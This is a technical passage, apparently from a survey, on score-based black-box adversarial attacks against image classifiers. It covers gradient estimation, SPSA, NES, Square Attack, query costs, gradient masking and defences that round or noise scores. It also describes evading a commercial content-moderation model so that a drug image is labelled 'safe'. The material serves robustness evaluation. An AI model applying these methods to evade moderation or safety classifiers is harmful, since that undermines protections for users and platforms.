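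In *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, an earlier version of the same work, Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2017) compared the cross-entropy and margin losses. With the cross-entropy, they had to use a probing step of δ = 1.0 instead of 0.01, because smaller changes to a pixel often left the output exactly the same. Even with this change, a single-step attack on an undefended ResNet-32 for CIFAR-10 succeeded on 49.1% of images with the cross-entropy and 86.0% with the margin. Over ten steps, the rates were 62.0% and 100%. The single-step cross-entropy perturbations were also about half as large, presumably because many estimated slopes were zero and those pixels did not change.

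In targeted attacks, the cross-entropy and the margin both had 100% success over ten steps. This fits the explanation, because the targeted cross-entropy depends on the probability of the target class, which starts out small and so keeps its precision.

Chen and Zhang's team called the logarithm essential to their attack. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) reports a test of a different attack with and without taking logarithms of the probabilities. Against a CIFAR-10 network, that attack needed an average of 107 queries with logarithms and 579 without.

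### The number of queries

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so one two-sided gradient estimate takes 2 × 784 = 1,568 queries, and an attack with 40 steps takes 62,720 queries. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so each estimate takes 6,144 queries and an attack with ten steps takes 61,440.

Bhagoji and colleagues reduce this by changing several pixels at once. At each step they divide the pixels at random into groups of k. For a group S, let v be 1 at the pixels in S and 0 elsewhere. Every pixel in the group then receives the same estimate:

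ĝᵢ = [ g(x + δv) − g(x − δv) ] / 2δk, for all i in S

This is approximately the average slope within the group. If four pixels have slopes of 5, 1, −2 and −1, the average is 0.75, so the attack moves all four upwards. The loss rises by about 3ε, compared with 9ε if each pixel had moved in its own best direction. As long as the slopes stay roughly constant, a grouped move never lowers the loss, but it wastes part of the budget on pixels that move in the wrong direction.

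With groups of eight, an MNIST image has 98 groups. One step takes 196 queries and 40 steps take 7,840, or about 8,000. These are the results for untargeted attacks on undefended models, with ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10:

| Attack | MNIST queries | MNIST success | CIFAR-10 queries | CIFAR-10 success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, every pixel | 1,568 | 92.9% | 6,144 | 86.0% |
| One step, groups of eight | 196 | 61.5% | 768 | 66.8% |
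| Many steps, every pixel | 62,720 | 100% | 61,440 | 100% |
| Many steps, groups of eight | about 8,000 | 98.4% | 7,680 | 99.0% |
| SPSA | about 8,000 | 96.7% | 7,680 | 88.0% |

Grouping greatly weakens a single-step attack, but it lowers the success of an iterative attack by less than two percentage points. The attacker draws new groups at each step, so a pixel that moved the wrong way with one group can move back with another. White-box iterative FGSM also reached 100% success on both models, so hiding the parameters gave them almost no protection. Targeted attacks are harder, but with groups of eight they succeeded on 97% of images for the ResNet-32 and 94% for a larger ResNet.

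An attacker who can query the target also doesn't need a good surrogate. In the 2017 version, examples transferred from the larger ResNet fooled the ResNet-32 on 99.0% of images but a simple convolutional network on only 33.7%. Examples made with estimated gradients fooled both networks every time.

ImageNet images require many more queries. Inception v3 takes an image of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 numbers, so estimating one full gradient would take 536,406 queries. ZOO instead picks 128 coordinates at random, estimates their slopes, updates only those coordinates, and repeats. It can also search for a coarse perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarge it to the size of the image, moving to a finer grid when progress stalls. On the finer grids, it samples more often from regions where the perturbation is already large, which tend to lie near the main object.

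### Random directions: SPSA and NES

An attacker can also change every pixel at once, in a random direction. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) works as follows:

1. Draw a random vector v in which each entry is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. Query x + δv and x − δv, and compute g for both.
3. For each pixel i, estimate the slope as [g(x + δv) − g(x − δv)] / (2δvᵢ).
4. Repeat with n random vectors and average the estimates.
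5. Take a PGD step with the averaged estimate, and start again from the new image.

Because vᵢ is +1 or −1, dividing by it is the same as multiplying by it, so the averaged estimate is

ĝ = (1/n) Σⱼ [ g(x + δvⱼ) − g(x − δvⱼ) ] / 2δ · vⱼ

For example, suppose an image has two pixels whose true slopes are 3 and 1. The direction (1, 1) gives a difference of 3 + 1 = 4 and an estimate of (4, 4). The direction (1, −1) gives a difference of 3 − 1 = 2 and an estimate of (2, −2). The two estimates average to (3, 1), the true gradient. In general, each pixel's estimate is its own slope plus the other pixels' slopes with random signs, and those other slopes cancel on average.

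Natural evolution strategies (NES) use the same formula but draw the entries of v from a normal distribution. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, derive it from a different starting point. Instead of raising g at one image, they raise its average over images with random noise u of size σ, and the gradient of this average needs only values of g:

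∇ₓ E[ g(x + σu) ] = (1/σ) · E[ u · g(x + σu) ]

Using each u together with its opposite, −u, reduces the variance and gives the two-sided formula again.

An attack can succeed with very rough gradient estimates. Ilyas and colleagues attacked Inception v3 using 50 queries per estimate, which covered 25 random directions. Since each image contains 268,203 numbers, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient should be about √(25/268,203), or 0.01, so the two are almost perpendicular. But the errors point in different directions at each step, while the small correct part adds up. With ε = 0.05 and a randomly chosen target class for each image, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images within a million queries.

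*A Note on Hyperparameters in Black-Box Adversarial Examples* (Hayes, 2018) tested how much the choice of random directions matters. On 1,000 ImageNet-like pictures, with ε = 0.05 and the least likely class as the target, every two-sided version succeeded on every image. With δ = 0.01, the median query count was 14,815 for normally distributed directions, 14,586 for SPSA and 13,719 for uniformly distributed ones. One-sided SPSA succeeded on only 9.9% of images at this δ, but on 99.9% at δ = 0.0001, where its median of 10,244 queries was the lowest of all. The improvement at smaller δ is expected from the Taylor expansion, since the one-sided error shrinks in proportion to δ.

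Bhagoji and colleagues found that SPSA was sensitive to δ and to the size of the attack step, and that it did worse than grouping in their tests. Hayes's results suggest that the two-sided method is not always sensitive to δ, though the two tests used different images and goals.

### Principal components and priors

Random directions ignore what the attacker already knows about images. Principal component analysis finds the patterns u₁, u₂, … along which a set of images varies most. An attacker with data similar to the training set can estimate slopes along only the first k patterns:

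ĝ = Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ [ g(x + δuᵢ) − g(x − δuᵢ) ] / 2δ · uᵢ

A single step with k components takes 2k queries. On MNIST, a single step with 100 components (200 queries) succeeded on 88.1% of images, compared with 61.5% for groups of eight with about the same number of queries. On CIFAR-10, a single step with 400 components (800 queries) succeeded on 66.9% of images, and groups of eight on 66.8%. Principal components probably help more with digits because digits vary in fewer ways than photographs do.

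The bandit attack, which Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry published in 2019, uses two other kinds of prior knowledge, as Krone and colleagues describe. Gradients at successive steps are similar, so the attack keeps its last estimate and corrects it. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar slopes, so it can estimate one value for a whole patch. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, write the correction as

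v ← v + h · [ g(x + η(v + ζu)) − g(x + η(v − ζu)) ] / (ηζ) · u

x ← Π( x + α · sign(v) )

Here v is the running estimate of the gradient, u is a new random direction, and h, η, ζ and α are step sizes. The two queries compare v shifted slightly towards u with v shifted slightly away from it. If the first gives the higher value of g, v moves towards u, and otherwise it moves away. The attack then moves the image by an ordinary signed step. NES starts each estimate from scratch and needs many queries before it moves the image, whereas the bandit attack can move it after two.

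### Square Attack: random search without a gradient

Square Attack, which Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2020, never estimates a slope. It tries a change and keeps it if the margin falls. Under an ℓ∞ budget, it works like this:

1. Add vertical stripes to the image, one pixel wide, choosing +ε or −ε at random for each stripe and colour channel. Query the result and record its margin.
2. Choose a square at a random position. The squares are large at first and get smaller as the attack proceeds.
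3. Inside the square, set the perturbation in each colour channel to +ε or −ε at random, replacing what was there. Set any pixel value outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest limit.
4. Query the new image. If its margin is lower than the recorded one, keep the change and record the new margin. Otherwise, discard the change.
5. Stop when the margin is below zero or the queries run out. Otherwise, return to step 2.

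Suppose the striped picture of a cat has a margin of 2.0 and the next five squares give margins of 2.3, 1.6, 1.7, 0.4 and −0.1. The attack discards the first and third squares, keeps the others, and succeeds after six queries in total.

Each proposal in Square Attack takes one query, and the attack uses the scores only to see which of two images has the lower margin. Every value of the perturbation is at the edge of the budget, except where a pixel reaches the limit of 0 or 1. If the loss is roughly linear, the best perturbation lies at that edge. Squares suit convolutional networks, whose filters respond to small neighbouring areas. The steps are far larger than those used to estimate gradients by finite differences, so a bumpy or flat loss surface near the original image hinders the attack less. Croce and Hein included Square Attack in AutoAttack as the only component that uses no gradients.

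SimBA and SignHunter also search by comparing scores. SimBA picks one direction from a fixed set, tries adding it and then subtracting it, and keeps whichever change helps. SignHunter looks for the sign of the gradient with respect to each pixel, not its size. It flips the signs for large blocks of pixels, then for smaller blocks, and keeps each flip that improves the attack.

### Query counts from 2017 to 2026

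*BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, implements 29 algorithms that query the target. The table compares some of the best-known attacks with RIBA, a 2026 attack by Krone and colleagues. All the targets are undefended, and all the attacks except ZOO are untargeted and have an ℓ∞ budget.

| Attack | Target | ε | Success | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
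| ZOO (2017) | CIFAR-10 | Minimises ℓ2 | Near white-box | about 510,000 | – |
| Groups of eight (2018) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 8/255 | 99.0% | 7,680 | 7,680 |
| Bandits (2019) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.05 | 98.0% | 186 | – |
| SimBA (2019) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 99.8% | 233 | 116 |
| Square Attack (2020) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| RIBA (2026) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 100% | 107 | 50 |
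| Square Attack (2020) | ImageNet, Inception v3 | 0.05 | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| RIBA (2026) | ImageNet, Inception v3 | 0.05 | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
| Square Attack (2020) | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 0.05 | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| RIBA (2026) | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 0.05 | 100% | 311 | 79 |

The ZOO figure comes from Bhagoji and colleagues, and the bandit result comes from *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*. Krone and colleagues measured the results for SimBA, Square Attack and RIBA.

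Later attacks do need fewer queries, but part of the table's fall from half a million to about a hundred comes from different stopping rules. ZOO keeps running after its first success to make the perturbation smaller, and the grouped attack always takes its full ten steps, while the later attacks stop as soon as the classifier is wrong. In a more equal comparison, Tu, Ting and colleagues (2019) found in *AutoZOOM* that their version of ZOO needed at least 93% fewer queries on average than the original to find a successful example or reach the same level of distortion.

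Most of the improvement had come by 2020. RIBA trains a small network on the results of earlier queries to predict how well a new perturbation would work. It uses these predictions to adjust its proposals 120 times for each real query, which replaces some queries with computation on the attacker's own machine. RIBA beats Square Attack on the CIFAR-10 network, but Krone and colleagues tuned its settings on that architecture and dataset, and ran the other attacks with the settings suggested for them. On ImageNet, RIBA has the lower median on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, but Square Attack has the lower mean on both networks. Krone and colleagues suggest that Square Attack's starting stripes, designed for convolutional networks, work less well on transformers.

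Mean query counts usually leave out failed attacks, which makes weak attacks look more efficient. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the bandit attack succeeded on 87.1% of images with a mean of 252 queries, under a cap of 1,000. If each failure counts as 1,000 queries, the mean rises to about 349. Differences in the perturbation budget can also be hard to spot. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) reports that its attack needs fewer queries than earlier ones, and lists a mean of 401 for Square Attack on ResNet-50. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* measured a mean of 134 for the same attack and architecture. The 2025 paper lists an ℓ2 limit of 5 next to the ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, so the two means may refer to different perturbation budgets.

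Some new attacks have no such budget. Chen and colleagues (2026) use score-based attacks to steer an image generator that reconstructs the original picture, and judge the resulting images by how natural they look. With 720 queries per image, the average accuracy of eleven ImageNet classifiers fell to 12.1%, compared with 17.7% under the best transfer attack they tested.

### A live service

Bhagoji and colleagues also attacked Clarifai's commercial models, without knowing anything about the training data. The service returned a confidence for every category, and these added up to 1, so the researchers could take logarithms and use the margin loss with random groups of pixels.

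Against the model for detecting sexual content and other "not safe for work" images, the attack succeeded on 20 of 21 images (95.2%), taking around 200 queries and a minute per image. Two hundred queries allow only 100 two-sided differences, so the groups must have been much larger than eight pixels. In a separate example, a content moderation model classified a photograph of a drug and a syringe as "drug" with a confidence of 1.0. After 197 queries, with a budget of 16 levels out of 255, it classified the altered picture as "safe" with a confidence of 0.67, although a person could still easily recognise the contents.

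The sample is only 21 images, which Bhagoji and colleagues chose themselves. Even if the images had been drawn at random, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 76% to almost 100%. The test does show that the attack works on a commercial system at little expense. According to Ilyas and colleagues, Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500. At that price, 200 queries cost about 50 cents, and the 62,720 queries of the full MNIST attack would cost about $150.

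Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision, which gave them less information. It returned scores for a varying number of labels, and the scores did not add up to 1. They started from a photograph of a dog and gradually blended in a picture of skiers while keeping "dog" among the returned labels. The final image looked like the picture of skiers, with no pixel differing from it by more than 0.1, but the service labelled it "dog".

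### One score vector compared with one label

A label from a ten-class model carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information, and almost none near a correctly classified image. A vector of ten probabilities contains nine independent numbers, all of which can change with every query. From two such vectors, an attacker can calculate the slope of the margin between every pair of classes, and so can also compare possible target classes without extra queries.

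Ilyas and colleagues compared attackers with and without access to a score, using closely related targeted attacks on Inception v3 at ε = 0.05. When the attacker could see only the top class and its score, the attack succeeded on 93.6% of images with a median of 49,624 queries. When the attacker could see only the top label, the attack succeeded on 90% of 100 images with a median of 2.7 million queries, about 54 times as many. The label-only attack had to estimate a substitute for the score by adding random noise to the image and counting how often the target label appeared.

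Label-only attacks now need far fewer queries than they did. According to *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), a targeted one usually needs 10,000 to 50,000, which overlaps with Hayes's medians for score-based attacks from 2018. For untargeted attacks, the gap is still wide. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), the best score-based attacks need only dozens of queries, while label-only attacks need thousands.

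## Score-based attacks on defences that appeared robust

The original tests of ensemble adversarial training did not include attackers who can query the target and read its scores. Bhagoji and colleagues ran such attacks on two networks they had trained with this method, a small convolutional network for MNIST and a ResNet-32 for CIFAR-10. The training data included FGSM examples computed on the network being trained and on other, fixed networks, three for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10. Without an attack, the MNIST network classified 99.2% of images correctly and the CIFAR-10 network 91.7%.

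The table shows the success rates of untargeted attacks, with ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The transfer results come from the 2017 version of the paper, in which Bhagoji and colleagues used an undefended surrogate that had supplied no examples for training the defended models. The score-based attacks use finite differences to estimate the slope of the margin with respect to each pixel.

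| Attack | Steps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred | One | 3.1% | 9.7% |
| Transferred | Many | 4.9% | 15.9% |
| Score-based | One | 6.2% | 12.2% |
| Score-based | Many | 96.4% | 100% |
| White-box | One | 6.2% | 13.3% |
| White-box | Many | 96.2% | 100% |

Taking many steps on a surrogate, or a single step using the target's own scores, helped the attacker only a little. The defence failed when the attacker took many steps and used fresh scores from the target at each one. An evaluator who tried only the transfer attacks would have reported 95.1% robust accuracy for the MNIST network, but the true figure is at most 3.6%. The network's obscurity to those attacks is therefore at least 0.964 − 0.049 = 0.915.

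These rates count every wrong answer, so about 8 points of each CIFAR-10 figure are errors that the network makes without any attack. The iterative MNIST attacks used 1,000 images. The published paper gives the same number for CIFAR-10, but the 2017 version gives 100. The smaller number would not change the conclusion, because 100 successes in 100 attempts would put the true rate above 96% with 95% confidence.

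These iterative score-based attacks took over 60,000 queries per image. With about 8,000 queries, success against the defended MNIST network fell to 51.0% using principal components and 32.0% using random groups of eight pixels. Both methods succeed on over 98% of images when the network is undefended. On CIFAR-10, their success rates against the defence were still 82.7% and 90.8%, respectively. The defence therefore increased the number of queries needed, mainly on MNIST, but even the least successful of the 8,000-query attacks succeeded far more often than the best transfer attack.

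Transfer attacks also ranked the defences wrongly. Bhagoji and colleagues compared three kinds of adversarial training on the same architectures:

| Source of training examples | MNIST, best transfer | MNIST, iterative score-based | CIFAR-10, best transfer | CIFAR-10, iterative score-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM on the network itself | 16.5% | 76.5% | 30.2% | 100% |
| FGSM on itself and fixed networks | 4.9% | 96.4% | 15.9% | 100% |
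| Iterative FGSM on the network itself | 11.5% | 11.6% | 23.2% | 54.6% |

Ensemble adversarial training performs best of the three defences against transfer attacks on both datasets, but against the iterative score-based attack it performs worst on MNIST and ties for last on CIFAR-10.

### Hidden gradients and misleading gradients

A score-based attack might succeed where a transfer attack fails for two possible reasons. The target's gradients may be useful but hidden, in which case the attacker can reconstruct them from the scores. Or the gradients may be misleading, and the attacker may find a slope that they do not show by comparing the scores of images some distance apart. A white-box attack distinguishes the two cases, because it should do about as well as the score-based attack if the gradients are only hidden, and worse if they are misleading.

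The results of Bhagoji and colleagues fit the hidden-gradient explanation. On all six defended networks, the score-based and white-box success rates differ by less than three percentage points for both single-step and iterative attacks. Tramèr and colleagues had already reported that iterative white-box attacks worked against their ensemble-trained networks, and a black-box attacker could use the output scores to exploit the same weakness.

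Gradient masking also affected the estimated gradients. On the MNIST network trained on its own FGSM examples, a single-step attack succeeded on 2.8% of images with estimated gradients and 2.9% with exact ones. When Bhagoji and colleagues first took a small random step, as R+FGSM does, the success rate with estimated gradients rose to 32.2%. Their probing step of δ = 0.01 was too small to reach beyond the region around each image where the gradients were misleading.

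### A margin with ripples

A one-dimensional example shows how the size of the probing step matters. Suppose that an attacker can move an image a distance t along some direction, with t between −0.3 and 0.3, and that the margin is

m(t) = 1 − 4t + 0.05 sin(200t)

The margin falls steadily to the right and is −0.215 at t = 0.3, so an adversarial example exists there. The sine term adds ripples that are low but steep. The derivative is

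m′(t) = −4 + 10 cos(200t)

At t = 0 the derivative is +6, which wrongly suggests that the margin falls to the left. An attacker who follows it in tiny steps moves left and gets stuck at about t = −0.006, where the margin is still 0.977.

A two-sided finite difference with probing step h gives a different slope at t = 0:

[m(h) − m(−h)] / 2h = −4 + 0.05 sin(200h)/h

| Probing step h | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
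|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated slope | 5.93 | 0.55 | −4.54 | −3.54 |

The finite difference equals the average derivative between −h and h. When this interval covers several ripples, their rises and falls mostly cancel. The ripples can change the estimate by at most 0.05/h, so the estimate always has the correct sign if h is above 0.0125. With h = 0.05, the estimate stays between −4.54 and −3.46 wherever the attacker is, and the attack moves steadily right until the classifier is wrong.

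With a probing step of h = 0.001, the attacker can use the same scores but moves in the wrong direction. To avoid misleading gradients, the attacker must therefore use steps that are wide compared with the bumps in the loss surface.

### Which defences fell to finite differences

Uesato and colleagues attacked five defences in 2018, using SPSA for some and gradients for others. They set ε to 2/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and tested 1,000 images per defence, except for PixelDefend, where they could test only 100.

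| Defence | Earlier type of attack | Accuracy | New attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression (ImageNet) | Transfer | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | Transfer | 75% | SPSA | 10% |
| Guided denoiser (ImageNet) | Transfer | 75% | PGD on the full defence | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Transfer from 21 fixed patterns | 36% | Gradients averaged over random choices | 1% |
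| PGD training (CIFAR-10) | PGD | 47% | SPSA | 51% |

An ordinary gradient attack produced the largest drop, from 75% to 0%, against the guided denoiser. This defence, which won the NIPS 2017 competition, uses a neural network to clean the image before classification. Its designers described one of their tests as white-box, but they had computed the perturbations on the classifier alone. Uesato and colleagues ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier together, as a single network. The drop came from including the denoiser in the attack, so it is not evidence that finite differences can overcome misleading gradients. The result for random resizing and padding also came from a gradient attack.

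The results for JPEG compression and PixelDefend are better evidence that finite differences work. JPEG's rounding shatters the gradient, but SPSA changes every pixel by 0.01 at once, which is apparently enough to push some values past a rounding threshold and change the scores. PixelDefend's long loop makes the gradient vanish, but SPSA needs only the final scores.

Athalye and colleagues broke PixelDefend without finite differences, using BPDA to reduce its accuracy to 9%. This is very close to the 10% under SPSA. Two such different attacks would be unlikely to give such similar results by chance, although the SPSA figure comes from few images and from a faster version of the defence that Uesato and colleagues wrote themselves.

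These attacks measure how robust the models are, but they are weaker evidence of what an outsider could do in practice. SPSA used batches of 8,192 for up to 100 steps, which amounts to at least 819,200 queries for an image on which it never succeeded. Uesato and colleagues point out that PixelDefend's slowness may have hidden further adversarial examples that a longer attack would find.

### k-Winners-Take-All

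Some defences make gradients misleading on purpose. In 2020, Xiao and colleagues proposed k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA), which keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. If k = 1 and a layer outputs 3.10 and 3.09, the next layer receives (3.10, 0). A tiny change to the image that raises the second output to 3.11 switches this to (0, 3.11). Many such switches make the network's scores jump as the image changes.

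On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, Xiao and colleagues reported 13.1% robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 with k-WTA and 50.0% when they added adversarial training. They regarded transfer from an independently trained copy of the network as the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed, because two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly internally. They added that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so these attacks usually can't disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less.

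Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, ten times as many as in the original evaluation. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the margin along a random direction, changing the image by no more than 0.1%, and found nearly flat stretches separated by sudden jumps. A gradient gives the slope of the current stretch but no information about the next jump.

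The final attack estimated the slope over a much larger region, using 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps. The perturbations had a standard deviation of 8/255, equal to the full perturbation budget. Accuracy fell to 0% for the k-WTA network with ordinary training and 0.16% for the one with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy for PGD training without k-WTA, although on a different network, so k-WTA seems to have prevented adversarial training from working.

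The paper describes this attack as using finite differences, but its formula averages the gradients at the random points. The two differ for a function with jumps. On a staircase, for example, the gradient is zero on every step, so the average gradient is also zero, while a finite difference across several steps measures the descent. The formula also divides by the size of the noise, which makes sense for differences in loss but not for an average of gradients, so the formula is probably a misprint.

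### When both kinds of attack fail

The network that Bhagoji and colleagues trained on iterative FGSM examples held up much better on MNIST, where their score-based attack succeeded on 11.6% of images and the white-box attack on 11.0%. The corresponding CIFAR-10 network did less well, misclassifying 20.9% of images without an attack, 54.6% under the score-based attack and 57.3% under the white-box attack. Bhagoji and colleagues suggest that this kind of training needs a larger network.

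Uesato and colleagues compared SPSA and PGD more closely on their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, which kept 51% accuracy under SPSA and 47% under PGD. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images, so counting an image as robust only if both attacks fail would lower the accuracy from 47% to 46.8%. The two attacks also reached similar margins on almost every image.

This agreement is evidence that small ripples in the loss were not the main reason for PGD's failures. Such ripples disrupt a gradient attack much more than an attack with wide probing steps, so SPSA should otherwise have succeeded on many of the images that PGD missed. A small advantage for PGD is normal, since exact gradients contain no sampling noise.

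If a score-based attack reduces accuracy much more than a gradient attack does, something is wrong with the gradient attack. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, trained a network on FGSM examples with ε = 16/255. The network kept 77.0% accuracy under FGSM at 8/255, but only 1.0% under SPSA. PGD, a multi-step gradient attack, reduced accuracy to zero, so the gap between FGSM and SPSA was due to the weakness of a single-step attack.

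SPSA and PGD can give similar results and still both overestimate robust accuracy. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) trained a large CIFAR-10 network using 200,000 extra unlabelled images. With ε = 8/255, it kept 64.9% accuracy under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD with 200 steps and 20 random starts. The two attacks reached similar final margins, which the paper presents as evidence against gradient masking. But a third attack, which targeted each possible class in turn, cut accuracy to 56.3%. On some of the images where PGD had failed, the third attack's result depended on the random starting point, which suggests that there was some gradient masking.

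SPSA and PGD can fail together because both search step by step from near the original image. A small change to the earlier example makes this happen. If the ripples are ten times as high and ten times as wide, the margin becomes

m(t) = 1 − 4t + 0.5 sin(20t)

The derivative at t = 0 is still +6, but the finite difference with h = 0.05 is now +4.41, so both attackers move left. They get stuck at nearly the same margin, 0.774 for the gradient attack and 0.775 for the score-based attack, even though the margin at t = 0.3 is −0.34.

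Something similar may have happened with two published defences that Gomes tested on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

| Defence | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Scatter | 67.5% | 67.0% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 73.5% | 73.0% | 39.0% |

The robust accuracies measured with PGD and SPSA differ by only half a point on each defence, but both are at least 28 points too high. Doubling the perturbation budget did reveal a sign of the problem. Feature Scatter's accuracy under PGD fell only from 67.5% to 61.5%, whereas a more reliable defence's accuracy fell from 59.0% to 33.0% in the same test.

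Gomes ran SPSA for only 15 steps with 256 samples per step, so the attack may also have been too weak. SPSA left one network with 12.0% accuracy even though it had no defence, while PGD reduced that network's accuracy to zero.

### Why a failed score-based attack proves little

A score-based attack can fail simply because it makes too few queries. Uesato and colleagues tested this in 2018 on an undefended ImageNet network, using 100 images, ε = 2/255 and up to 300 steps. The network has no real robustness, but its measured accuracy depended heavily on the number of samples per step:

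| Samples per step | SPSA | ZOO |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 10% |

An evaluator who ran only ZOO with 256 samples might conclude that this network was highly robust. As with transfer attacks, an undefended network is a useful control. If the attack can't break the undefended network, its failure on a defended one is very weak evidence of robustness.

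Passing this control is not enough, because a defence can make adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. In *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019) ran targeted SPSA attacks on adversarially trained ImageNet networks, with ε = 16/255, a batch size of 4,096 and 100 steps. One network, DENOISE, kept 63.7% accuracy, compared with 66.0% without an attack. PGD with 1,000 steps reduced it to 43.4%. Zoran and colleagues took SPSA's weaker results as further evidence against gradient masking, but acknowledged that these results were of little use for judging which network was more robust. An attack that rarely succeeds is also a poor test for masking, because it would probably fail whether or not the gradients were misleading.

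The choice of loss can matter just as much. Against the ensemble-trained MNIST network, the iterative score-based attack of Bhagoji and colleagues succeeded on 96.4% of images with the margin loss but only 24.2% with cross-entropy. The white-box attack with cross-entropy succeeded on 93.0%, so the loss itself was adequate. The score-based attack probably did worse with cross-entropy because it required a coarse probing step of 1.0, the full range of an MNIST pixel.

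That coarse attack did slightly better than the others on the MNIST network trained with iterative FGSM, succeeding on 14.5% of images compared with 11.0% for the white-box attack. This may indicate mild gradient masking. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) similarly finds that, across most defences, the score-based Square Attack is weaker than 500-step PGD on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet, but stronger on MNIST. So even if the attacks agree on one dataset, they still need to be compared on others.

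Defence papers often check that black-box attacks do no better than white-box ones, but some test only transferred examples. In *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021), the defended network keeps 70.1% accuracy under transferred PGD and 44.8% under white-box PGD. This comparison is weak evidence against misleading gradients, since transfer attacks are often weak even when the target's gradients are misleading, as with k-WTA. The network's 39.4% accuracy under AutoAttack is more informative, because AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which uses output scores instead of gradients.

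*Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) is a better comparison. Its networks are about as accurate under AutoAttack as under a strong gradient-only attack, so Square Attack and AutoAttack's other components found few additional adversarial examples.

A score-based attack may also fail because the defence distorts the scores. GCD, the defence in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, does this deliberately, adding about 15% to the time per prediction. When an attack on such a model fails, all the adversarial examples may still exist, and an attacker who does not depend on the scores may find them.

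## Defences that alter scores or monitor queries

Score-based attacks rely on small differences between scores, so a defender can try to hide or falsify those differences without retraining the model. The defender can round the scores, add noise to them, reshape them or withhold them, and can also watch for suspicious sequences of queries. Most of these measures leave every image's predicted label unchanged, so all adversarial examples against the original model still work, though they may be harder to find.

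### Rounding

Bhagoji and colleagues rounded the probabilities of their undefended models to two decimal places. The success rate of even their iterative attacks fell from almost 100% to at most 28.0% of images. But they kept the attacks' original settings, including a probing step of 0.01 for the margin loss. On CIFAR-10, where they stored pixel values from 0 to 255, that step is a hundredth of one brightness level. They left attacks designed for rounded scores to future work.

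An adaptive attacker would at least try a larger probing step. In the earlier example, the picture of a cat has a probability of 0.844 for "cat". Near this point, lowering the cat's logit by 0.01 lowers its probability by about 0.0013. The table shows how much the scores differ between the two queries of a two-sided difference, assuming that the image has 3,072 numbers, that the logit's slope is +0.02 or −0.02 for each, and that the other logits stay fixed.

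| What the attacker changes | Probing step δ | Difference in logit | Difference in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel value | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.00005 |
| All values, random directions | 0.01 | about 0.022 | about 0.003 |
| All values, random directions | 0.05 | about 0.11 | about 0.015 |

Rounding almost always hides the first difference and hides the second about 70% of the time. The third always shows because it is larger than the rounding unit of 0.01. The attacker can use a probing step of 0.05 even when the perturbation budget is 0.031, because only the final image has to stay within the budget.

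Rounding works better on a very confident model. With two classes, the runner-up's probability rounds to 0.00 until the logit margin falls to about 5.3. An attacker who starts at a margin of 20 sees scores of 1.00 and 0.00 for most of the way to the decision boundary, so the scores don't show which changes reduce the margin. Starting from a transferred example might get the attack past this flat region, but the paper does not test that.

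### Random noise and repeated queries

Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, proposed adding random noise to every probability. This can change the answer. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the true class leads some other class by Δ, the other class overtakes it with probability

P = Φ( −Δ / (σ√2) )

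where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The cat leads the dog by 0.73, so a 1% risk of error allows σ = 0.22. A picture with a lead of only 0.1 allows σ = 0.03. The paper's own formula divides by the variance, 2σ², instead of its square root. For the cat picture it would permit σ = 0.40, and the actual risk would then be almost 10%.

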